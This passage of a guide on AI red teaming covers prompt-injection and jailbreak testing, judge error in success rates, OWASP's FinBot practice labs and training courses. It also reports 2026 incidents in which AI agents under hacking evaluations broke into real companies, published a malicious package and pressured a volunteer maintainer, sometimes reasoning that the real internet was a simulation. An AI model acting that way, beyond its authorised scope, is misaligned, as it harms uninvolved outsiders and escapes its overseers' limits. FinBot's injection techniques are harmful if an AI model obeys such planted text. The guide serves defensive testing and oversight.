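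Other defences have failed in the same way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes earlier work in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and a separate evaluation in which they bypassed all eight defences tested against indirect injection. These results show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will perform once attackers know about it. They cover only particular defences under test conditions, so they don't show that every defence fails.

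An adaptive test can also exaggerate the danger to a particular company. In the web-agent benchmark, the adaptive attacker could query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and learn from its responses. The shop could limit how often a stranger can try, and many dishonest customers wouldn't study its filters. The benchmark therefore separates adaptive from non-adaptive attackers, and a supplier's report should too.

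A staged test can provide both figures. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) started with existing attacks and, if earlier stages failed, used a language model to revise the attack against the defence for ten rounds. It recommends making such attacks a standard part of testing. For the shop, the stage at which an attack succeeds would show whether a casual customer could copy it or only someone with time and skill.

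### Mistakes by the judge

Testers need a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In the shop's refund test, they can check the payment log. When the goal is harmful text, researchers usually use an automated judge, such as a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that researchers rarely check these judges. Automated scanners have the same weakness, which Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) call evaluator instability in *When Scanners Lie*.

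*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge.

Two judges ranked the models in opposite order. One found Llama 2 easier to attack (4.4% versus 1.9%), though that gap could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of comparisons. The other found Llama 3 easier to attack (7.7% versus 3.5%). A human annotator found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

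The judges made different mistakes. The one that favoured Llama 3 missed many of that model's fake news stories and reviews. The other flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff used: when a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% counting only 5s.

Wan and colleagues had only one person label the responses, and both models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. All eight judges rated a second, much stronger attack as successful far more often than the first. Large differences can survive a change of judge when small ones do not, so Cisco's gap between 88% and 8% is probably reliable, but the one between 11% and 13% is not.

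If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the rate. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate combines the two:

observed = true-positive rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the true success rate. Solving for it gives:

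*p* = (observed − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a supplier reports an attack success rate of 12%, and its judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. In 1,000 attempts, about 82 really succeeded, and the judge correctly counted 74 of them. It also wrongly counted 46 of the 918 failures as successes, so more than a third of the 120 reported successes were mistakes.

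The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the supplier estimated the 5% from a test in which the judge wrongly counted five of 100 failed attacks as successes, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The corrected success rate could then be from about 1% to 11%. When attacks rarely succeed, testers need to check many failures by hand, because even a small false-positive rate can produce most of the apparent successes. A negative result from the formula means the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, either by chance or because the error rates don't fit this system.

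The judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on each, it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. A supplier comparing two models should therefore check its judge on answers from both.

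### What to ask a supplier

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) recommends measures that suit the system, according to Help Net Security. For a simple chatbot, a supplier could report how often it leaks data, but for the shop's assistant the supplier should also report how often the model makes unsafe tool requests.

An overall score can mislead even when its formula is published. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe a public Cisco leaderboard that weights single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally and calls scores of 85% or more "excellent". GPT-5.4 would score 86% by that formula, based on its rates in the May study, although about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks against it succeeded. Cisco publishes the separate rates beside the score, and a buyer should ask any other supplier to do the same.

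The shop could put these questions to a supplier before signing a contract:

- What exactly counts as a success, and which goals will you test? The shop should see a sample of the prompts and remove any that would be harmless to answer.
- How many attempts will you make at each goal, and over how many turns? The report should give the rate per attempt and the rate per goal separately.
- Will you adapt the attacks to our filters? The supplier should say how many queries it needed and what it knew about the defences.
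- Who or what judges the answers, and how often is it wrong? Besides verifying the serious findings, someone should check a sample of the failures, or nobody will know what the judge missed.
- Which model version and settings did you test? The Grok result shows why "the latest version" isn't a sufficient answer.
- Can you replay a successful attack? OWASP's criteria call for logs that let a supplier repeat an attack of several steps exactly. The supplier should also run it afresh, because a replay shows what happened once and new runs show how often it happens.
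- Where will our data go? The supplier should say how long it keeps prompts and answers, who can see them, and whether it passes them to another company's model.

usd (2026), in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”*, objects that OWASP's division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a simple chatbot may have access to sensitive data or internal services. It also thinks the criteria put too much weight on automated tools and too little on the rest of the application. usd sells manual security testing, so it benefits from this argument, but the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers exploited supports the last point. The shop should therefore ask whether the price includes the refund service and the email system as well as the assistant.

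If a small buyer cannot afford a supplier that does all this, it is better to test a few goals with many attempts each than many goals with a few attempts each. With 600 attempts, the shop could make 300 varied attempts to get an improper refund and 300 to get another customer's data. If none succeeded, it could rule out success rates above about 1% for each goal. If it spread the 600 attempts over 60 goals, ten failed attempts at one goal would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%.

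## Tests that reached outside companies in 2026

A badly contained test of an AI agent can harm a company that has nothing to do with the test. In 2026, while developers and outside testers were measuring how well AI agents could hack, agents broke into the systems of several organisations that had never agreed to take part.

These were capability tests, in which the model is the attacker, unlike in the shop's refund test. Evaluators give the model tools and a practice network, usually with its filters off. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how well a chatbot resists attack. They matter to ordinary red teams because an agent told to attack the shop's assistant poses a similar danger. It is also a persistent program with hostile instructions and the means to carry them out.

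### Anthropic's disclosure

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had ended in break-ins at three organisations.

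All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which breaking into a practice system reveals a token that proves success. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models' security, supplied the environments. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed.

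In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious code package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model also failed to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

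Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It had trouble contacting one organisation, and the first two it reached had not detected the break-ins.

### Why the break-ins went unnoticed

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

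Checking a sample of the records would probably not have helped. With only six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the break-ins usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little use because it also flags the attacks the model is supposed to make.

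In August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that its full review had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that a much wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious as these four. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but it called this an initial scan, and the incident Anthropic missed is a reason to wait for the fuller one.

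### Mistaken belief or reckless behaviour?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to training failures. The models had false information about their surroundings and kept describing the real internet as a simulation. If that was the whole explanation, an accurate prompt and a closed network would solve most of the problem.

By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation of the incidents. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

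The researchers applied the same method to the most reassuring incident, in which the internal model had decided to stop its attack. When they restarted the model, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack and went ahead much less often.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, a red team would be unwise to rely on an agent's judgement to protect outsiders.

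### What changed before testing resumed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal ones. It also paused for several weeks some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

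Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and added an automatic monitor that can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. External tests had resumed on these terms by 31 August, although some of the reinforcement learning remained on hold.

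One of the recommended practices is to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. The statement would then be false, and the model might treat real companies as part of the exercise.

Evaluators must also confirm that the exercise can be solved. In two of the July incidents, the model started looking elsewhere because it couldn't reach its intended target. Checking that the target is running takes minutes. It also helps keep the result valid, because failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

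### One outside tester, several developers

Irregular's environments were also involved in incidents at Meta and Google. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it had learned of the incident from Irregular.

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It guessed a password in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified a company as real. This limited the damage, but the model already had access by then.

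| Developer or evaluator | Who was responsible for the environment | Internet access | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular; Anthropic wrote the prompt | Open by mistake | Anthropic reviewed its records |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told Meta |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told Google |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute itself | Open on purpose | The institute's security monitoring raised an alert |

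The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but ComplexDiscovery connects it with a separate OpenAI incident.

Irregular says the later disclosures all concern the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its staff had chosen a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The single-scenario account doesn't fit well with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. If several scenarios were involved, switching off one would not make the others safe.

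Irregular controlled the network and chose the name, so it had the best chance of preventing the break-ins. But Anthropic supplied a model without its usual filters, wrote a prompt that didn't limit where the model could look, and had the records that showed what happened. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible rule for any client, because an outside company whose data an agent has taken won't care which of the two made the mistake.

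### The UK institute's test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

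The agents used a connection that AISI had given them and did not escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. A team that only checks whether an agent can break out of its sandbox would have missed the problem.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts on an outside website, and later agents found and used them. AISI could not clear them by resetting its own machines.

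AISI's set-up also made the behaviour more likely. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some prompts led some agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But some agents went outside the limits even when they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompts would not have been enough to prevent this.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have detected the activity up to three days earlier.

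Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, and that results without it may underestimate a model. AISI accepts the need for realism but now requires evaluators to justify access each time. Irregular's argument is weak for most application tests. An agent that attacks a copy of the shop's assistant needs to reach only that copy and its own model, and the shop can install any other tools the agent needs in the test environment beforehand.

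### Terms for a test plan

If the shop hires a supplier that uses an agent to attack the shop's assistant, the plan should start with written authorisation that lists each system the agent may attack and forbids everything else. The shop can give permission only for systems it controls, so it needs consent from its payment provider, for example, before the agent may touch the provider's service. The supplier should put the same limits in the agent's prompt.

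The plan should require someone to check that the network is isolated before each run by trying to reach forbidden addresses from inside the test environment. Invented companies and customers should use domain names reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test", which no real company can register. Irregular's experience shows that checking once that a name is unregistered is not enough, because someone can register it later.

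Each of these checks needs a named owner. In Anthropic's case, two capable companies failed to notice an open connection. The plan could assign the network to one of the supplier's engineers, have the shop's developer confirm the result, and list a phone number for each.

Live logging should cover the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its explanations. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The shop can avoid this by raising an alarm on any attempt to connect to an address outside the approved list, whatever reason the agent gives.

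The same alarm should trigger software that ends the run at once, and a person should then decide whether to stop the other runs. The agent also needs a way to abort its task. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it had been unable to do so. Before anyone restarts the test, the team should save the logs and work with the companies that run the outside websites to remove anything the agent left there.

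Finally, the plan should say who will notify an affected company, how soon, and what evidence they will share. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to inform the users the agent had contacted. A supplier should also have to tell other clients that use the same environment. Irregular did so in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

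Whether to tell the public is more disputed. Google informed the three companies but saw no need for a public statement because its model had done no damage. The press reported the news in September. The argument for publishing is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own incidents. Outsiders also have few other sources of information. That may change, because METR can now publish its findings about Anthropic's incidents without the company's prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

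These terms fit in the planning phase of OWASP's Manual, which already covers the written scope and the rules of engagement. The replay logs in OWASP's criteria for buyers are no substitute for live logging, because a supplier can keep them without anyone watching the test as it runs. A supplier can also promise to "follow OWASP" without agreeing who checks the network or who phones the outside owner of a database the agent has entered, so the shop should look for all six terms in the contract.

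## FinBot: practising on a deliberately vulnerable agent

FinBot is an open-source system that OWASP made insecure on purpose so that testers can practise attacking AI agents without endangering anyone outside the exercise. It imitates a company's vendor management software, with agents that approve vendors and process their invoices. All the vendors and bank details are invented. Learners attack FinBot through a web browser in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise.

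The current platform went live in April 2026, when OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) described it as the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", a reference to OWASP's insecure online shop, on which web testers have practised for years. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2025) walks through an earlier FinBot demo. That demo had a single agent and covered only goal manipulation, in which an attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

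### Six agents and five tool servers

*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes six agents. Helen Oakley works for the software company SAP and Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa for the AI security company Straiker, and both helped create the platform.

| Agent | Job | How an attacker can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Passes tasks and background information to the other agents | It can pass on false information with a task |
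| Onboarding | Assesses new vendors | It reads what vendors write about themselves |
| Invoice | Approves or rejects invoices | It reads invoice descriptions and notes from earlier decisions |
| Fraud and compliance | Reviews vendors and their documents | It reads files that vendors upload |
| Payments | Sends money | It follows altered tool descriptions |
| Communication | Emails vendors | It follows altered tool descriptions |

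The agents act through five tool servers, which handle files, payments, email, tax calculations and system administration. Learners can play several roles. As a vendor, they register a company, upload documents and submit invoices. As an attacker, they can rewrite the tool descriptions that the agents read. As an administrator, they can give tasks to a finance assistant and watch what the agents do.

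When a vendor submits an invoice, the application stores its description in a database. The orchestrator gives the invoice number to the invoice agent, which fetches the description and adds it to a prompt that also contains the company's confidential approval rules. Because the vendor's text now comes from the company's own database, it can pass for internal data. According to SC Media's *OWASP launches FinBot to help developers secure AI agents* (2026), company names and uploaded documents can carry instructions in the same way.

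### How FinBot detects success

FinBot's software awards between 100 and 500 points when it detects a particular result, such as the approval of an invoice that should have gone to a person. There is no secret token to find, as there is in a conventional CTF. Using hints lowers the score. The platform had 19 challenges in April 2026.

Judging attacks by their results suits language models because an attacker can often reach the same result in several ways. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a competition in which some teams solved the final challenge without exploiting the feature the organisers had expected them to. The organisers accepted their solutions because they had still broken the safety or data-access rule.

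Some of FinBot's detectors are more dependable than others. In the challenge to delete another vendor's file, the detector only has to compare the file's owner with the learner's vendor. In the challenge to extract the invoice agent's rules, a language model scores the leak from 0 to 100, and the learner needs at least 80. This detector can make the same mistakes as any automated judge. It also reads only the agent's final summary, so rules that leak into the agent's notes don't count, even though a vendor can read those notes too.

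Some challenges give full points for a plausible business story but only half for crudely telling the agent to ignore its instructions. This encourages learners to try different methods, though both attacks would cost the company the same amount.

### Goal manipulation, from the rule to the repair

In one goal manipulation challenge, a person must review any invoice for more than $10,000 from a low-trust vendor. The learner first submits such an invoice with a plain description, and the agent will probably reject it or hold it for review. The learner then submits another for the same amount, with a description that makes the payment sound urgent and already agreed. If the agent approves the second invoice, the learner has solved the challenge.

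The agent can make this mistake because the rule is only a sentence in its prompt, next to a setting that strongly favours fast approval. The model weighs the rule against the vendor's unverified story. Oakley and Modalavalasa conclude that the invoice-approval tool must enforce the rule.

The exercise is less convincing as evidence that the story changed the decision. Oakley and Modalavalasa summarise it as the same vendor and amount with different framing, but their instructions also bring the due date forward, so two things change at once. Learners also keep rewriting the second invoice until a version succeeds. If the agent approved 10% of these invoices whatever their wording, a learner who sent one plain invoice and up to ten persuasive ones would have a 59% chance of seeing the plain one fail and a persuasive one succeed. To find out whether the wording mattered, a tester would have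 to send both versions many times, as the online shop's testers did with their refund requests.

Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), an automated review of the older demo's code, found that the function that approves an invoice marks it as paid without comparing the amount with the review threshold. Praxen recommends making that comparison inside the function, before any payment takes effect, and sending invoices above the threshold to a person. A vendor could still deceive the model, but the model could no longer approve those larger payments by itself.

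Moving the rule into code isn't enough if the code has exceptions. When the model is unavailable, the demo falls back on fixed rules, which can also approve a large invoice if the description sounds urgent enough. The demo's filter for suspicious descriptions only flags them. Anyone who can reach the administrator's pages can change the agent's goals and settings without logging in, so an attacker might raise the threshold. Praxen therefore recommends requiring a login for these pages and removing the editable goals.

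On the new platform, an onboarding agent sets a vendor's trust level partly from what the vendor writes, and another challenge is to get a high-risk vendor approved as low-risk. An approval function that relied on the trust level would depend on a second agent that the vendor can influence. Applying the $10,000 limit to every vendor would be safer. The function should also add up recent invoices, or a vendor could split a $12,000 bill into two of $6,000.

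Praxen's specific repairs are more useful than its totals. It reports 15 findings, five of them critical, but the developers wrote many of these faults deliberately. It also checks the code against a list of rules that seems to come from Praxen's own example files, so code that breaks a rule may still follow OWASP's design.

### What the event logs show

FinBot records each agent's actions, which lets learners see how an attack worked. In one challenge, the learner alters the email tool's description so that the tool seems to require vendors' financial details. The learner then switches to the administrator's role and asks the finance assistant to send vendors a routine message, such as a holiday notice.

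The assistant looks up the vendors' bank details and emails them to an outside address. It has permission for each step, but a holiday notice doesn't require anyone's bank details. An administrator who read only the assistant's reply might see nothing wrong. In the abstract for his talk *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action*, Modalavalasa says that records of an agent's steps can reveal it drifting from its task even when its output looks reasonable, but he gives no figures for how reliably they do so.

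When FinBot sends an action to a guardrail for checking, it includes the tool's name, the exact input, the time, and identifiers for the session and workflow. The workflow identifier lets an investigator connect steps taken by different agents. To find the cause, the investigator also needs a history of changes to the tool descriptions, because the attacker may have altered one days earlier. The older demo would have been much harder to investigate because, as Praxen found, it stored each decision in the invoice record, which someone could later overwrite, and kept no record of changes to the agent's goals.

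An agent's log can also fail to show an attack inside the tool itself. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a real tool package whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data. The agent's log might show only ordinary tool use, so defenders should also monitor the tool server's network traffic.

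### The SANS workshop

Oakley and Modalavalasa taught a three-hour FinBot workshop on 21 April 2026 at a SANS summit on AI and cybersecurity. After a short introduction, learners worked through six labs.

| Lab | Minutes | What the learner does | What the lab teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Extracts the invoice approval rules | Vendors' text and confidential rules share one prompt |
| 2 | 20 | Gets a large invoice approved for a low-trust vendor | A rule in a prompt is guidance, so the tool must enforce it |
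| 3 | 15 | Deletes another vendor's file through the chat assistant | The website checks who owns a file, but the assistant's file tool does not |
| 4 | 25 | Makes the finance assistant send out vendors' bank details | Tool descriptions are untrusted input |
| 5 | 20 | Makes the vendor chat assistant run a harmful script | A vendor's assistant should not have system administration tools |
| 6 | 25 | Connects a guardrail that checks invoice approvals | A guardrail can inspect an action however the attacker caused it |

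The order is useful because each attack prepares learners for a later step. They extract the rules in the first lab, then use what they learned to get past them in the second. In the third, they compare the files visible on the website with those the assistant can find, so they understand the fault before they exploit it.

Detection is one of the workshop's stated aims, but it has no lab of its own. Learners look at the activity records during and after their attacks, when they already know what they did. A defender usually starts with a strange record and has to find the cause. An instructor could have learners practise this in pairs, with one carrying out an attack and the other trying to reconstruct it from the records.

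The five attack labs take 95 minutes and the defence lab takes 25. In the defence lab, before an agent takes any action, FinBot sends that action to a checking service, which returns "allow" or "block". The instructors provide the service, so learners only need to connect it and trigger an invoice approval. They earn the points when the service returns "block".

The block doesn't stop the approval. The workshop's slides show the approval as prevented, but its more detailed lab guide explains that the guardrail is passive and the tool still runs. A company that copied this set-up would only be warned of an approval it thought it had blocked. To stop a payment, its developers would have to make the tool wait for the guardrail's response and not run if none came.

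The lab also doesn't test whether the guardrail lets valid invoices through. Learners can trigger it with a small invoice that the agent was right to approve, so a guardrail that blocked every approval would earn full points, even though the company could then pay no one. The lab would teach more about setting policy if the guardrail also had to let several ordinary invoices through. An optional challenge, Carte Noire, is closer to this because its guardrail must block outgoing messages that contain personal data.

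Learners also need a way to decide when an action requires a person's approval. Help Net Security describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which requires human approval for any agent that has all three abilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta". FinBot's finance assistant has all three, and would still have them without its general network tool because it could send the data by email.

### What a practice range leaves out

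OWASP does not appear to have published figures on how many people use FinBot, how many solve each challenge, or whether they become better testers. In August 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project held a hackathon at the DEF CON security conference that included a FinBot demonstration. The event page lists 100 attendees, but this does not show how many people use the platform. The workshop's certificate is weak evidence of skill, because learners could request it after the third lab and the guide sets no minimum score.

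Completion figures would help, but they wouldn't measure learning. In the competition that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 217 of 504 registered participants solved at least one challenge. About 98% of them solved the easiest one and 34% solved the last. The 98% is high almost by definition, because the organisers counted participants as active only if they had solved a challenge. The figures also don't distinguish what people learned during the event from what they already knew. To measure learning, an instructor could test people on an unfamiliar agent before the course and on a similar one some weeks later.

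A range also gives learners little practice in scoping. They accept a participation agreement and can then attack whatever the challenges cover. For the older demo, OWASP's *Meet FinBot* tells learners to stay within the exercise's intended design. In a real engagement, someone must find out who owns the payment service and get their permission.

FinBot learners also know that every challenge has a solution, so it makes sense to keep trying. A tester working for a client has no such assurance and must decide when to stop and how to report attacks that failed. Some results are also less clear-cut than a FinBot score. If an agent reveals one approval threshold but not the others, the client and the tester have to decide whether that matters.

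FinBot is recent and needs no installation, whereas a real finance department may depend on an accounting program that nobody has changed for 15 years. If the program's supplier controls the approval function, the department can't add a check inside it. Developers may have to put a separate service between the agent and the program and make sure the agent can't bypass it. If several employees share one account, the logs may not show who approved a payment.

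Learners using FinBot don't have to persuade anyone at its imaginary company to agree to a repair. A real finance manager might object that reviewing every invoice over $10,000 would delay payments and annoy suppliers. The tester would need to explain how often the attack worked, what it could cost and how many extra reviews the repair would create. An instructor could add practice in this to the workshop by having learners write a one-page report on the second lab and defend it to someone playing the finance manager.

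## Courses, labs and certificates in AI red teaming

FinBot gives testers a few hours of practice on one kind of system. Several companies sell longer training, and two, OffSec and Hack The Box, launched competing certificates in the same week of spring 2026. The certificates are too new to have much of a track record, so buyers have to judge them mostly by what candidates must do to earn them.

### Comparing the programmes

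A buyer should first check what a course teaches people to attack. In SANS's *SEC535*, a course on "offensive AI", students use AI to gather intelligence, exploit software and write malware, and they could finish its 14 labs without testing a chatbot.

Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer*, OffSec's *AI-300* and Cybrary's *AI for Red Teams* all teach people to attack AI systems, but the depth varies widely.

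| | Hack The Box | OffSec | Cybrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner does | Builds small models, then attacks models, their data and the applications around them | Attacks agents, document searches and the servers behind them | Takes short lessons on threat modelling and types of attack |
| Expected background | Web security, Python and some mathematics | Solid security skills and basic knowledge of AI | Basic IT and security |
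| Study time | About 19 days | 50 to 100 hours | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Price | $550 a year, with the examination | From $1,749, with the examination | Free lessons |
| Assessment | COAE: a seven-day practical examination with a report | OSAI: a 24-hour practical examination, then 24 hours for the report | Certificate of completion |
| OWASP and ATLAS | OWASP's lists for LLMs and for machine learning | Neither named in the syllabus | Both, with the 2025 LLM list |

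The 19-day figure comes from *Hack The Box Academy*, a learner's review of the path. At eight hours a day, that is about 150 hours, which the reviewer spread over two months.

Hack The Box's annual plan used to cost $490. *Hack The Box Academy Pricing 2026*, by its competitor HackerDNA, gives the price from 12 October 2026 as $550, including two exam vouchers. Hack The Box's *Pricing changes on HTB Academy* confirms that annual plans still include vouchers. Students can study the same modules for $10 a month, so finishing in two months would cost $20, excluding the exam.

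OffSec (2026) divides its course into 11 modules, most of them about systems built around language models. These cover agents that impersonate one another, poisoned document stores and tool servers, so the course suits someone testing a system like the online shop's assistant. OffSec planned to release some modules after the launch, so buyers should check that all of them are ready.

Cybrary's lesson on frameworks uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, so most of the identifiers it teaches are out of date.

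Three other options suit people who want something narrower:

- Microsoft's AI red team teaches Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)*. The course uses ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list, and covers ordinary software flaws and responsible AI as well as attacks specific to AI.
- TryHackMe, a training site, offers an examination called AI1. BigFawn, in *AI1 Exam Guide*, describes 13 practical scenarios on threat modelling, prompt injection, supply chains and data poisoning. Candidates have 48 hours but should need only six to eight.
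- GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* introduces a free game with five challenges on agent security. Its author begins with OpenClaw, the assistant that MITRE investigated.

Providers also make claims about careers, which are best read as advertising. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) says AI expertise is becoming a requirement for senior red-team jobs, but gives no figures. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming - Associate (AIRTA+)* offers successful candidates an "exclusive job board", but access to a job board doesn't show how many of them find work through it.

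### The Hack The Box path, module by module

The path has 12 modules with 230 sections between them.

| Module | Sections | What the learner does | Where it helps in an engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of AI | 24 | Reads about the main kinds of machine learning | Background |
| Applications of AI in InfoSec | 25 | Trains a spam filter and two other security tools | Understanding the target |
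| Introduction to Red Teaming AI | 11 | Studies OWASP's lists and Google's security framework | Surface mapping |
| Prompt Injection Attacks | 12 | Profiles a model, then tries injections and jailbreaks | Reconnaissance and attack |
| LLM Output Attacks | 14 | Uses a model's output to attack web pages and databases | Attack and escalation |
| AI Data Attacks | 25 | Poisons training data and hides code in model files | Attack, if the client trains or downloads models |
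| Attacking AI: Application and System | 14 | Attacks tool servers and other software around a model | Attack and escalation |
| AI Evasion: Foundations | 12 | Gets messages past a spam filter with few queries | Testing filters |
| AI Evasion: First-Order Attacks | 23 | Uses gradients to design misleading inputs | Attack, if the tester has the model's weights |
| AI Evasion: Sparsity Attacks | 28 | Misleads a model by changing only a few pixels | As above |
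| AI Privacy | 21 | Infers whether a record was in the training data, then trains models that reveal less | Assessing impact, and repair |
| AI Defense | 21 | Builds guardrails and learns how attackers evade them | Repair |

The path covers more than most LLM testers need. The three modules mainly about LLM applications (prompt injection, output attacks, and applications and systems) together have 40 sections. The three evasion modules, which deal with classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), have 63.

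Learners also struggle with those modules. In *Retex*, Belt, a penetration tester who earned the certificate, reports that his attacking skills transferred easily but the mathematics did not come easily. He found the module on data attacks and the last two on evasion the hardest. *Hack The Box Academy*, another learner's review, describes trouble with the same three modules and the use of ChatGPT to decode the notation. Both reviewers finished, and people who gave up are less likely to write reviews, so the path may be harder than these accounts suggest.

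The basic idea is simpler than the notation. During training, software calculates how each of the model's weights affects its error and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how each part of the *input* affects the error, and adjusts the input to make the error larger. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every part of the input by the same small amount in whichever direction does more damage:

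new input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the input)

Here ε (epsilon) is the size of the change. Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For example, a classifier might multiply 10,000 pixel values by weights with an average size of 0.01 and add up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction then moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which can be enough to change the answer even though the picture looks the same.

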